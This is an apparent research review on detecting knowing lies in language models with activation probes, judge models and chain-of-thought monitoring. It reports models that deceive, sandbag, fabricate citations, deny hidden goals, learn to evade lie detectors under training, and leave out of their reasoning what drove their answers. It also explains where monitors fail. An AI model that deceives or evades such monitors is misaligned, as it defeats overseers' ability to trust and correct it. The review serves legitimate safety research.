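Finally, the researcher tests the probe on a topic left out of training, because a probe could otherwise succeed by learning facts about cities. Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network, instead of a logistic classifier, on five topics and tested it on the sixth. Its accuracy averaged 71% for one language model and 83% for another. With the first model's best layer, the probe reached 81% on cities but only 62% on chemical elements.

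They also explain how a model can come to represent a statement as false only after writing it. Models write one token at a time, and when GPT-4 was given the opening "Pluto is the smallest", it completed the sentence with the false claim that Pluto is the smallest dwarf planet. A probe at the end of that sentence might correctly detect an error that the model did not represent when it started. A reading taken before the false words is therefore better evidence of what the model knew than one taken after them.

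In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) found a simpler method that worked about as well in larger models. They subtracted the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones and used the difference as the truth direction. In Llama-2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers were over 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. Marks and Tegmark also checked that their probes were not just detecting likely text. After "The city of Paris is not in", the largest model gave "France" a higher probability than any other country, although it makes the sentence false. Probes trained to tell likely text from unlikely text did worse than chance on sets of statements like this one.

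### Searching for truth without labels

Labels restrict a probe's training to statements that people can already check, whereas raters approve errors mostly on questions they can't check. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels. They wrote out each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" (*x*⁺) and once with "No" (*x*⁻), and subtracted each group's average activations so that the probe could not simply detect the last word. They then trained a probe to minimize

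*L* = [*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]² + min{*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻)}²,

averaged over all questions. The first part penalizes inconsistency, since the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" should add up to 1. A probe could satisfy it by always giving 0.5, so the second part penalizes any pair in which neither probability is close to zero. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, scores of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and scores of 0.9 and 0.8 give 1.13.

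The formula doesn't mention truth, but Burns and colleagues hoped that few features other than truth would be so consistent. Their probe was right 71.2% of the time on average, against 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When they put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. One would expect this pattern from a model that knows more than its answers show. But the misleading prompts hardly affected most of the other models, so the result depends largely on one model.

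The two methods date from 2022 and 2023, and the models are long out of date. The objections to the methods still apply because current probes use the same basic design.

### Other features that fit the training data

Negation caused the first serious problem for these probes. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probe on a larger model, where it classified 81% to 83% of scientific facts correctly, depending on the layer. On negated versions of such statements, its accuracy was 37% to 41%, worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised this only to between 53% and 60%. The probe had evidently learned a feature that correlated positively with truth in simple positive sentences but negatively in negated ones.

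The method without labels did no better in their tests, with accuracy between 50% and 57%. The probe on the last layer gave sentences without a negation an average score of 0.97 and their negated versions 0.04. It had learned to detect "not", which satisfies both parts of the loss almost perfectly.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. Let *h*(*q*) be 1 if question *q* has the property and 0 if it doesn't. A probe that gives *p*(*x*⁺) = *h*(*q*) and *p*(*x*⁻) = 1 − *h*(*q*) is always consistent and confident, so its loss is zero. The property a probe learns therefore depends on what stands out in the activations. When Farquhar and colleagues added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews, accuracy at telling good reviews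 from bad fell to 50%, and many of the probes sorted the reviews perfectly by the added word.

They also added a sentence giving the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes learned her opinion instead. In a subtler version, the prompt described only Alice's general outlook. Nearly half the probes still learned her view on the questions where her outlook was relevant. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting values. A chat model always writes as some character, so a probe may similarly read what the assistant is supposed to say.

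Levinstein and Herrmann also warn that a probe could track what is commonly believed, and Marks and Tegmark accept that the statements they used can't separate truth from common belief. This is a serious weakness for approved errors, because an answer that fooled a rater often fits what people already think. A probe that tracked common opinion would score it as true, even if the model knew it was false.

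Learning to predict text may lead a model to represent something close to truth but tied to its context. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a tiny model on text in which true statements tended to appear with true ones and false with false. The model first memorized individual facts and later learned to separate true statements from false ones, which helped it predict what came next. A feature learned this way could partly reflect what kind of text the model is reading, which would fit the shifts Lampinen and colleagues saw over a conversation.

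The training labels can also be ambiguous. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) trained Gemma 2 9B on a game in which it had to report a secret 0 or 1 truthfully to an ally and give a rival the opposite. The model learned to deceive the rival every time. With an ally, the truth and the answer the game calls for are always the same, so a truth probe trained only on conversations with allies could learn either one. On conversations with rivals, where the two are opposites, that probe had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth, which is equivalent to 0.994 for the answer the game calls for. The low score therefore doesn't show that the model had buried the truth, and a probe trained on both kinds of conversation ranked the truth perfectly from the same activations. However, the prompt stated the secret number, so this probe may have read a stored copy of the input rather than anything like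 a belief.

### Probes for truth and probes for lying

A truth probe gives a score to a statement. To apply the knowledge condition, the evaluator runs it on the wrong statement that the model asserted. A low score suggests that the model represented the statement as false, which bears directly on the third clause of the three-part test. A lie probe tries to detect the act of lying, which also involves what the model is trying to do. If each worked ideally, they would give these readings:

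| What the model does | Truth probe's score for the statement | Lie probe |
|---|---|---|
| Sincerely states a false belief | True | No lie |
| States something it believes false | False | Lie |
| Speaks for a fictional character | Usually false | No lie |
| Misleads with a statement it believes true | True | Depends on its training examples |

The case in the last row is a practical problem. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some open models can reliably deceive with misleading statements that are not false. Even a truth probe that works well has no falsehood to detect in such cases.

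Researchers train most lie probes by instructing a model to be honest or deceptive. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) paired the same simple fact with two prompts, one telling the model to pretend to be honest and the other to pretend to be deceptive, and trained a probe to distinguish which prompt the model had received. They left out the last five tokens of each statement, so the probe read only text like "The blue whale is the", which doesn't yet show whether the claim is true. This solves the timing problem in the Pluto example. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that such probes detect an intention to deceive, but a probe could also succeed in this training by detecting the instruction to deceive. A model that learned to mislead raters through RLHF has received no such instruction.

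Their generic probe made mistakes that fit this worry. It often flagged harmless fiction as deceptive. In one test, the model played a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation, and the probe flagged a truthful reply about the 737 MAX. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may score the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie, which would be the wrong result for the knowledge condition.

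### Readable information and used information

Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and predicting the opposite. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but the uncle doesn't believe them and invests his own money according to what he does believe. A probe's answers can likewise be accurate without being the model's beliefs. This is why Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards for belief include use, which requires that the model rely on the representation the probe reads when it produces its output.

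Marks and Tegmark tested for use by altering activations. They gave Llama-2 statements about Spanish words and had it label each one "TRUE" or "FALSE", then added the truth direction to the activations for false statements. Let *D* be the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", averaged over statements. The size of the effect is

(*D*_changed − *D*_false) / (*D*_true − *D*_false).

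The effect of shifting a model's internal state along a probe's direction is 0 if the shift does nothing, and 1 if the model now labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labels true ones. On the 13-billion-parameter model, a direction found by subtracting averages had an effect of 0.85, while one from a logistic probe trained on the same statements about cities had an effect of only 0.33. Yet the two probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well, so a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to whether the model uses the direction the probe found.

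A strong effect on behaviour doesn't prove that a direction represents truth. The direction that separated likely text from unlikely text had an effect of 0.70, but it was a poor guide to truth on negated statements. An evaluator therefore needs both accurate classification on varied statements and a change in behaviour.

These experiments also asked the model to judge truth, and a model may use a representation for that task but not when selling a camera. To test the shopping assistant, researchers could change "not waterproof" to "waterproof" in its activations while it writes to the buyer. If its recommendations or warnings changed, it was using the fact during the sale; otherwise, it may have been producing the same pitch for every camera.

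### One direction or several

*Truth is Universal* addresses the failures on negation by using two directions, one that tracks truth in all sentences and one that reverses when the sentence contains a negation. A classifier built this way was right on 94% of simple statements and 95% of more complex lies. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) argue in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that this picture describes one stage in the model's processing. In Llama 3.1 8B, the reversing direction dominates in the early layers and the general one dominates in the middle layers. The two are about equally strong at layer 12, which the earlier work had studied. A probe trained on affirmative statements about cities ranked negated ones almost perfectly backwards in layers 4 to 10 and correctly in later layers. Depth can't fully explain the failures, since Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed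 in the last layers of a different model.

Researchers also disagree about whether one direction works across subjects and tasks. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that truth probes generalize well and that more capable models represent truth more consistently when a statement is negated. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes for different tasks rely on almost entirely different parts of the activations and transfer poorly.

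Question difficulty probably explains some of this disagreement. Poulis and colleagues found that truth became readable early for simple facts but much later for arithmetic and for counting the cities on a list that are in a given country. Probes generalized worse when judging a statement took several steps. Telling the model to assess whether a statement was correct also changed the direction.

For deception, the evidence favours several directions over a single one. Natarajan and colleagues tested probes on ten sets of honest and deceptive replies. The generic probe had an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single alternative reached 0.721. Picking the best specialized probe for each set gave 0.797, which is a ceiling because they chose each probe after seeing the results. On MASK examples where the model knew the facts, the generic probe scored 0.374, worse than chance, while a probe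 trained on prompts about lying under pressure scored 0.697. Across 2,000 probes, the wording of the training prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of facts explained 2.5%.

Probes trained on part of a set and tested on the rest did far better, with an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. So the activations contain enough information to separate the honest and deceptive replies in each set, though some of that information may be specific to the set. But to train these probes, the researchers needed labelled examples of the kind of deception they were looking for.

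### Training against a probe

Penalizing a model whenever a probe flags a lie may make the model honest, or it may teach the model to tell lies that the probe misses. Both happened in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025), which gave simulated raters a lie detector. As in the shopping experiment, the prompt contains an awkward fact, such as an app having shown unsuitable content to children, and someone asks about it. The raters scored undetected lies highest, honest answers next and detected lies lowest. Under some conditions, more than 85% of the trained model's answers were deceptive and evaded detection. A more accurate detector, or a stronger penalty for moving away from an honest starting model, produced honest models instead. Training on a fixed set of replies kept deception below 25% at realistic levels of detector accuracy.

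The detector in this experiment read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, not those of the model being trained. The evasive models therefore learned to give replies that the detector did not flag when it read the frozen copy. Their own activations might still have indicated that those replies were false, but the reported evasion rates don't measure this.

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, also took readings from a frozen copy of the model, but used them to reward Gemma 3 12B for correcting or withdrawing false claims. With the probes still flagging likely errors, the system produced 58% fewer false claims. Only 10 points of that reduction came from fewer errors in the first draft, and the rest from corrections. Reading a frozen copy prevents the model from earning reward just by changing its activations, although it can still learn wording that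 scores well. The probes had learned to imitate another model's fact-checking, so a high score meant that a claim was probably wrong, whether or not Gemma knew that.

Probes can also keep working after this kind of training. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025), training a model on preferences derived from a probe left toxic content largely detectable, and retraining the probe afterwards restored high accuracy. Retraining is harder for lying than for toxicity, which people can recognize in the text. Retraining a lie probe requires fresh examples of known lies, and Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack examples they can label with confidence.

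The signals a probe reads can shift during training even if nobody trains the model against the probe. Jayabahu cites a study in which reinforcement learning with no penalty from the probe, on tasks with checkable answers, reduced a deception probe's average AUROC on unfamiliar subjects to 0.376. A probe that worked before RLHF therefore needs to be tested again afterwards.

### Why an alarm counts for more than silence

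An alarm from a probe can be much stronger evidence than silence from the same probe. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified reports by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. When the researchers set it to flag 1% of neutral turns, it detected 18.9% of the deceptive runs, and at 2% it detected 56.8%. Suppose an evaluator thinks an answer is as likely to be a lie as not, and uses a probe that flags 18.9% of lies and 1% of honest answers. An alarm raises the probability of a lie from 50% to 95%, but silence lowers it only to 45%.

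An alarm is less likely to be correct when lies are rare. If one answer in a hundred is a lie, an alarm from the same probe raises the probability of a lie to only about 16%. *AgentDecept* obtained its activations by replaying Gemini's transcripts through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash. Its probe could therefore detect that GLM represented a report as false, but it had no access to Gemini's internal states.

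A positive reading supports the claim that a model knowingly said something false if the reading comes from the model that wrote the answer, at or before the point where the false claim appears, and if the probe works on similar questions, including negated ones. The probe should also not give positive readings on the same model's honest errors. Otherwise it may be detecting that an answer is wrong, which the evaluator already knows. The evidence is much stronger if changing the activations along the probe's direction also changes what the model does in that conversation.

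If a probe doesn't flag a wrong answer as a lie, that is only weak evidence of an honest error, as with the failed probe on Wen and colleagues' RLHF model. The model may have known the right answer, but the probe may have read the wrong layer or learned to track common opinion, or its threshold may have been too strict. Models trained to lie are a particular concern because AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that activation-based detectors become much less accurate on them. An unflagged answer is good evidence of an honest error only if the probe has already caught most known lies of the same kind from the same model.

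## Testing lie detectors on models whose beliefs are known

Cooney and colleagues point out that any test of a lie detector is circular, because showing that a model believed the opposite of what it stated is itself lie detection. The test can therefore include only lies that some other method has already exposed.

Suppose a model tells 100 lies, and researchers can establish its contrary belief in 60 of them. A detector catches 54 of those 60 but only 8 of the other 40. Its measured detection rate, based on the 60, is 90%, but its true rate across all 100 is 62%. In practice, researchers couldn't calculate the true rate, because they wouldn't know which of the model's other answers are lies. Cooney and colleagues suspect that lies that one method can identify may also be easier for other methods to detect, which would inflate detectors' scores. Smith and colleagues note that many of the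 problems with testing probes also affect detectors that just ask the model follow-up questions, such as whether it lied.

Researchers can partly avoid the circularity by building a model organism, which is a model trained to have a known hidden belief or behaviour. They don't have to discover the belief, but they still have to check that training produced a belief and not just the behaviour.

### Evidence of belief in earlier model organisms

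Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of openly available model organisms and looked at how their makers had checked for belief.

| Family | What the models learned to do | Evidence of belief beyond the trained behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Password Lock | Perform badly unless the prompt contains a password | None |
| Sandbagging Auditing Games | The same, with other behaviours added as distractions | None |
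| AuditBench | Show one of 14 hidden behaviours and not confess to it | None |
| Taboo | Give hints to a secret word without stating it | The word never appears in the training data |
| Secret Side Constraint | Follow an encoded instruction while denying that they can decode it | The decoded instruction never appears in the training data |
| Soft-Trigger | Do worse on yes-or-no questions when the prompt contains a trigger phrase | The phrases used in testing never appear in the training data |
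| Gender Secret | Treat every user as one gender and deny knowing the user's gender | Answers fit that gender in new tasks where it matters |

A password-locked model may have learned to imitate a weaker model without any notion that it is underperforming. Auditing Games says that its models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging", which means underperforming on purpose. A Taboo model could have learned which hints suit which prompts without representing the secret word. Cooney and colleagues consider Gender Secret the best case among the seven, but their own tests found that its models often failed to act on the belief.

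A detector that flags no lie in such a model may be right, because the model may not be lying. This makes earlier failures hard to interpret, including those on Liars' Bench, which uses three of these families as well as prompted lies. The Liars' Bench paper reported near-chance balanced accuracy for two kinds of detector in many settings. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest statements cleared, so 0.5 is chance. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a monthly research digest, detectors failed on Liars' Bench especially where the transcript alone doesn't show whether the model lied. The labels in those cases depend most on evidence of what the model believes, and some of that evidence was weak. The benchmark's Gender Secret model, trained to treat users as male, did so in only 49% of the new tasks that Cooney and colleagues gave it. Other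 labels in the benchmark are doubtful because their answer keys are disputed.

### Thirteen models that reason about what they hide

Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 organisms of their own, of seven types, from two reasoning models, Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. One type believed that the user was male, another believed that the user was female, and a third deliberately failed at mathematics in English. The other four types came from AuditBench designs, such as a model that fabricates citations about AI safety and one that subtly promotes itself over its competitors.

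For each type, the team described the hidden behaviour in a system prompt and had the original model answer about 2,000 questions while following it. Another model made small corrections to the answers. The team then removed the system prompt and trained the original model on the answers and reasoning. One resulting model writes in its chain of thought that it knows the user is female and should deny knowing this, then tells the user it has no information about their gender.

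The team discarded any response whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. But training had also taught the model to write that reasoning, so it might do so without holding the belief. For the gender and mathematics types, the team used new tasks that depended on the belief without mentioning it, such as translation into French, where the grammar can depend on the speaker's gender. On 94% of new problems, including some disguised as interview puzzles, the mathematics organisms reasoned about underperforming. This is much better evidence of belief than earlier organisms had. The four AuditBench types had no such test, so the evidence for their beliefs is largely their written reasoning.

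### Prompted lies and trained lies

The team compared four detectors. GPT-5.5 Pro judged the whole conversation, including the chain of thought, and rated its confidence that the model had lied. The Apollo probe was trained on simple facts paired with instructions to be honest or deceptive, a method from an earlier study whose reported success depended partly on a miscalibrated threshold. A new probe, Did-You-Lie, read the model's activations as the model answered a yes-or-no question about whether it had just lied. The last detector used 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions and looked for a pattern in the probabilities of the model's answers.

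The first test used prompted lies. The team gave 31 models, ranging from 2 billion to a trillion parameters, trivia questions that they could answer correctly under a neutral prompt, and then added one of 64 prompts that induced lying or one of 64 that induced honesty. All four detectors worked better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. This is encouraging for current systems, since much of the earlier evidence came from weak models. The result doesn't show that lies acquired through training also become easier to detect as models become more capable.

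On the trained organisms, the three detectors that don't read the reasoning did much worse.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The balanced accuracy and AUROC results differ somewhat because the team set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses. A detector that flags 5% of lies and 1% of honest answers has a balanced accuracy of 0.52, even if it usually scores lies higher than honest answers. The Apollo probe's AUROC of 0.75 shows that its scores still had some value for distinguishing lies from honest answers, but its threshold was wrong for these models. An evaluator can't easily find the right threshold without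 known lies from the model.

To find out whether training had caused the drop, the team gave the original model the gender instructions as a system prompt. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions still scored close to chance, so they seem unsuited to this kind of lie, whether the model is trained or prompted to tell it. The Did-You-Lie probe reached 0.85, so its lower score on the trained model probably comes from the training.

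The judge that read the reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained organisms. This is partly because the team built the test using only lies whose reasoning revealed the model's belief, so a judge that reads the same reasoning should do well. The score is little evidence of how well the judge would detect a model that misleads people without writing down that it is doing so.

Cooney and colleagues distinguish between using lie detectors to help auditors find bad behaviour and using them to support confident claims about belief, such as a 95% probability that a model doesn't believe it has a certain goal. A moderately reliable signal may be enough for the first use, but they conclude that current detectors are far from supporting the second. Classifying a single approved error under the knowledge condition requires a confident claim about belief.

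### A larger training set and a different result

Four months later, Hollinsworth and colleagues tested probes on seven of the same organisms and got much better results. Their training set, FIBS, contains 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. About three quarters of these are existing conversations with an added question, such as "Did you answer accurately?", and a reply that is either true or false. If the earlier answer was honest, "No" is the false reply, so the probe can't succeed just by learning which original answers were dishonest.

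In every transcript, the context shows whether the final reply is false, so the researchers could label the data without establishing each model's private beliefs. This avoids the circularity in training, but not in testing. To test whether the probes could detect lies that a transcript doesn't reveal, the researchers needed the organisms' hidden goals.

One comparison used two models that denied having a hidden goal in the same words, though only one of them had such a goal. With the reasoning removed, the strongest probe told the two apart with an AUROC of 99.5%. It flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the true denials, a balanced accuracy of about 95.5%. A judge reading only the visible text could not match this, because both models gave the same answer.

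That is a best case, since the same type of probe had a median AUROC of 90.8% across eight organisms. It scored between 90.4% and 99.7% on five of them, 81% and 83% on the two gender types, and 63% on the mathematics type. It scored highest on the only organism the researchers built themselves, the model that promotes Bird Labs to business customers. The fairest comparison is therefore between an AUROC of roughly 91% for this type of probe and roughly 75% for the Did-You-Lie probe.

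The choice of model probably explains little of that gap. Hollinsworth and colleagues used only the Qwen 3.6 organisms, while the earlier results also include the Qwen 3.5 versions, but the two models are closely related. Both teams also trained a separate probe for each organism.

The data and the probes differed more. The Did-You-Lie probe was trained on questions about which country a city is in, and it read one layer at one token. The most powerful FIBS probe is a small transformer, the type of network that language models use, and it reads six layers across the whole of the last exchange. But the result on hidden goals required neither the large dataset nor the large probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues also asked each organism "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". This measure, which uses no probe, had a median AUROC of 91.3%.

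The method of questioning is therefore a likely explanation. The wording probably mattered little, since Cooney and colleagues had tried asking whether the answer was truthful and got slightly worse results on prompted lies. But they read the activations behind whichever answer the model gave, while Hollinsworth and colleagues filled in both answers and subtracted one score from the other. If a topic raises the probe's score by 0.1 for both answers, the subtraction removes the effect. This may be especially useful when a model has learned to deny one particular thing.

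A probe in these tests might also be detecting a trained denial instead of a belief that the denial is false, because each organism learned to deny its own goal but had no comparable training for goals it lacks. Comparing two organisms that give the same denial removes differences in wording, but only one of them learned that denial as part of hiding a goal. A useful control would be a model trained to deny a goal it doesn't have. If the probe flagged that model too, it would be responding to the training.

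The low score on the mathematics organism shows how the circularity returns. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the model may not believe it has the hidden goal when it denies it. They cite other readings of its activations, and a rise in AUROC to 93% when the context included an example of the behaviour. Their explanation is plausible, particularly because they had removed the reasoning in which the belief appeared. It also fits with the organism reasoning about failing when it has a problem to solve. But if a low score can always be explained by the absence of the belief, the test can no longer show that the probe missed a lie.

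### Detecting falsehood instead of lying

Most of these tests compare lies with true statements. To sort approved errors, a detector must also avoid flagging sincere false statements as lies. The answer-key test by Hollinsworth and colleagues comes closest to testing this, because it compares a model's answer with the model's own settled answer, which may be wrong. In the other tests, a detector can score well by identifying false statements, regardless of what the model believes.

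In 2026, EleutherAI, a research group that works on open language models, published an account of a month-long competition to build lie detectors. Nineteen teams competed on tests inspired by Liars' Bench. EleutherAI's text-only method used a small judge model, which first answered the user's question without seeing the suspect model's reply. The judge then listed the claims in the reply and decided whether the reply was deceptive. Its instructions were to count a reply as deceptive if any claim was "confidently stated yet false". The method had an average AUROC of 0.926 on the competition's validation sets, and adding information from the suspect model's internals raised this only to 0.945.

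Under the knowledge condition, that instruction would mislabel every confident honest error as a lie. It worked in the competition because many of the lies were plain factual falsehoods, such as the claim that Fiji is a brand of bottled water and not a country. EleutherAI acknowledges that it is reasonable to ask how far this is really lie detection.

A further experiment shows how a judge can appear to detect what another model knows. EleutherAI found 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly in five attempts and 60 that it always got wrong, then paired all 120 with the same reply, in which the model says it doesn't know. The reply is false for the first 60 questions and honest for the rest, but its text contains no clue to which is which. Three judge models still told the groups apart with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76. Whether a judge could answer the question itself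 was an even better predictor, with an AUROC of about 0.82. Language models learn from similar text, so what one knows is a fair predictor of what another knows.

This gives an evaluator a reasonable starting estimate but no evidence about the particular answer. It would also fail badly on the cut passages in the QuALITY experiment, because a judge with the whole article would wrongly infer that the suspect model could answer the question too.

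EleutherAI also objects to how Liars' Bench defines a lie. In one example labelled deceptive, the model writes that Ankara is in Turkey and that it will give a deceptive answer for the exercise, then places Ankara in Luxembourg. A rater who read the whole reply would not be misled. EleutherAI's probes were as unstable as those in earlier studies. Each of the five linear probes it examined afterwards scored honest answers above lies on at least one new dataset.

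Training a whole language model to detect lies hasn't solved generalization either. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) used about 200,000 examples from 12 situations that prompt models to lie, such as playing a role with something to hide or being penalized for performing too well. Gemma 3 models were trained to say whether they had lied. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie used in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new types. A detector trained on denials of one ability worked on denials of another, but one trained on factual lies did not work on role play. The detectors seem to have learned what each situation looks like.

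Some of the labels may also have been wrong. When Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 review answers that contradicted a model's neutral answer, about 25% of the labels changed. For one form of flattery, in which models judge their own earlier messages, 46% changed. The review doesn't fully separate lies from errors, because its instructions counted a conflict with the known correct answer as a lie but also exempted honest mistakes. A detector trained on these labels could learn to detect either lies or wrong answers in general.

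In November 2025, Anthropic released a study of honesty and lie detection on 32 varied dishonest models. Simple methods again did best, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier*. Asking a model to classify its own statements gave an AUROC of 0.82, and first training it on unrelated examples of honesty raised this to 0.88. Probes and other activation-based methods did worse. Using varied models helps avoid tuning a detector to one kind of lie, but it doesn't establish that each model held a belief that contradicted what it said.

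### Models that learned to censor

Some models give false answers that researchers did not train into them for a test. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied models from Chinese developers that often refuse to answer questions, or answer them falsely, on subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. They wrote 90 questions on 12 such topics and checked the answers against more than 1,500 facts. The models sometimes answered correctly, which suggests they had the knowledge.

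To test this further, the researchers trained the models to be honest about unrelated subjects. Over ten attempts at each question, one Qwen model revealed 26% of the facts before this training and 73% after it. Nothing in the training data concerned the censored topics, so the facts must already have been in the model.

The researchers then asked the censored models to judge their own earlier answers, presented as the work of another model. They did this nearly as well as GPT-4.1 mini, which doesn't share the censorship. This shows that a model can recognize its statement as false in another context, but not that it did so while answering. Probe readings from the original answer are more direct evidence of that. Casademunt and colleagues trained probes on unrelated facts with instructions to be accurate or inaccurate, and these worked about as well as the models' own judgements on one Qwen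 model and less well on the other. On the same questions, Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only answers that a judge rated as clearly truthful or clearly deceptive, and their probes reached an AUROC of at least 98% on every model but the smallest.

### How close these models come to one trained on approval

None of these models is a good match for one that came to mislead raters through ordinary RLHF. Cooney and colleagues trained their model organisms on answers written under explicit instructions to hide something, and they warn that the organisms may still resemble prompted models. Ordinary RLHF involves no such instructions, and a model could learn from it to produce persuasive errors without representing a plan to mislead.

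Cooney and colleagues asked the citation-fabricating model whether it fabricates citations, and scored the detectors on its denials. The invented citations would have misled a rater who approved one of the model's answers, but the detectors did not have to classify those citations. So a detector might recognize a rehearsed denial and still miss an invented reference.

Cooney and colleagues describe an earlier model organism that comes closer in its aim, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden goal of pleasing reward models. The evidence of belief for this model is among the strongest in their survey, because it also exploited reward-model biases that its training had not covered. But its developers gave it that goal deliberately.

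The censored models come closer in origin, since commercial developers trained them for real use. But their falsehoods cover a fairly narrow set of subjects, and the models often know the facts. Raters are likely to make most of their mistakes on difficult questions, where a model may not know the answer, may be unsure of it, or may find it only after long reasoning. High scores on censored topics don't show that a detector can tell those cases apart.

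The shopping assistant studied by Liang and colleagues would make a closer test, because RLHF increased its false claims without any instruction to lie. A detector of knowing falsehoods should flag claims that contradict the product table but not guesses about features the table didn't mention, even though the model makes both in the same confident sales talk. Researchers would still have to assume that the model believed its table. The test would also cover only facts in the prompt, so approved errors about things a model learned in training would need a separate test.

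## What the model says about its own honesty

A model can provide evidence about its own honesty in two ways. It may write the right answer in its chain of thought before giving the user a wrong one, or it may admit, when asked later, that what it told the user was false. The wording of the question can shape the admission but not the chain of thought, which the model writes before anyone questions its answer.

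### A right answer in the reasoning

Suppose a shopping assistant writes in its chain of thought that the table lists a camera as not waterproof, that the buyer wants a waterproof one, and that calling it waterproof will close the sale. It then tells the buyer that the camera is waterproof. The model wrote down both the fact and the motive for denying it before it made the claim. This reasoning was also in the model's context when it answered, so the evaluator doesn't have to assume that a belief shown in one conversation persisted in another.

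Smith and colleagues consider cases like this generally unambiguous. They also expect such cases to be common among current models, because these models can do much less when they can't write out their thoughts. The most sophisticated deceptions the researchers know of all relied on written reasoning. In tests by Cooney and colleagues, the judge that read whole transcripts had a balanced accuracy of 0.99 on prompted lies by the reasoning model Kimi K2.5, but 0.53 on those by Llama 3.3 70B, which writes no reasoning.

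A chain of thought can contain the right answer without showing that the model lied. A model might consider the right option in a reading test, find an argument against it and sincerely settle on the wrong one. To show a lie, the reasoning has to end with the right answer as the model's conclusion. Changes of mind in the text seem to reflect real ones. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used probes to track which answer two large models favoured as they reasoned. Backtracking and sudden insights appeared almost only in responses where the probes also showed a large shift.

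### Why silence proves little

A chain of thought is faithful if it accurately reports what drove the answer. To test this, researchers put a hint towards a wrong answer in the prompt, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key, and check whether a model that follows the hint acknowledges it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it followed 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 models with public weights. Rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did.

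Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched the reasoning and the answers separately for words connected with the hint. Among 10,506 cases in which a model followed a misleading hint, these words appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4%, in both the reasoning and the answer in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 93.0% of cases but in none of its 819 answers. A rater who sees only the answer would therefore miss most of this evidence.

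Searching a model's reasoning for words can overstate how often it acknowledges a hint's influence, because a model can mention a professor without admitting that the professor's opinion decided its answer. Models' reasoning mentioned the professor in 97.5% of the cases where they followed that hint, but a language model judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence in only 53.9%. A quoted faithfulness rate should therefore include how it was measured.

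These figures don't measure how often models lie. A hint may have changed what the model believed, as a user's objection can, and failing to mention the hint is an omission, not a falsehood. The studies do show that a factor can determine an answer without appearing in the reasoning. For a model trained on human approval, that factor is more likely to be a habit than a hint in the prompt. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) cites recent work closer to that case, in which models' own values covertly biased their answers.

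A model's written reasoning can also lag behind its belief. On easy questions that mainly required recall, Boppana and colleagues could read a model's final answer from its activations long before a monitor could infer it from the text. On difficult science questions, they found reasoning that looked genuine. Written reasoning may therefore be most informative on the hard questions where raters make most of their mistakes. It is less informative about a simple fact, such as whether a camera is waterproof, which a model may have decided before writing anything about it.

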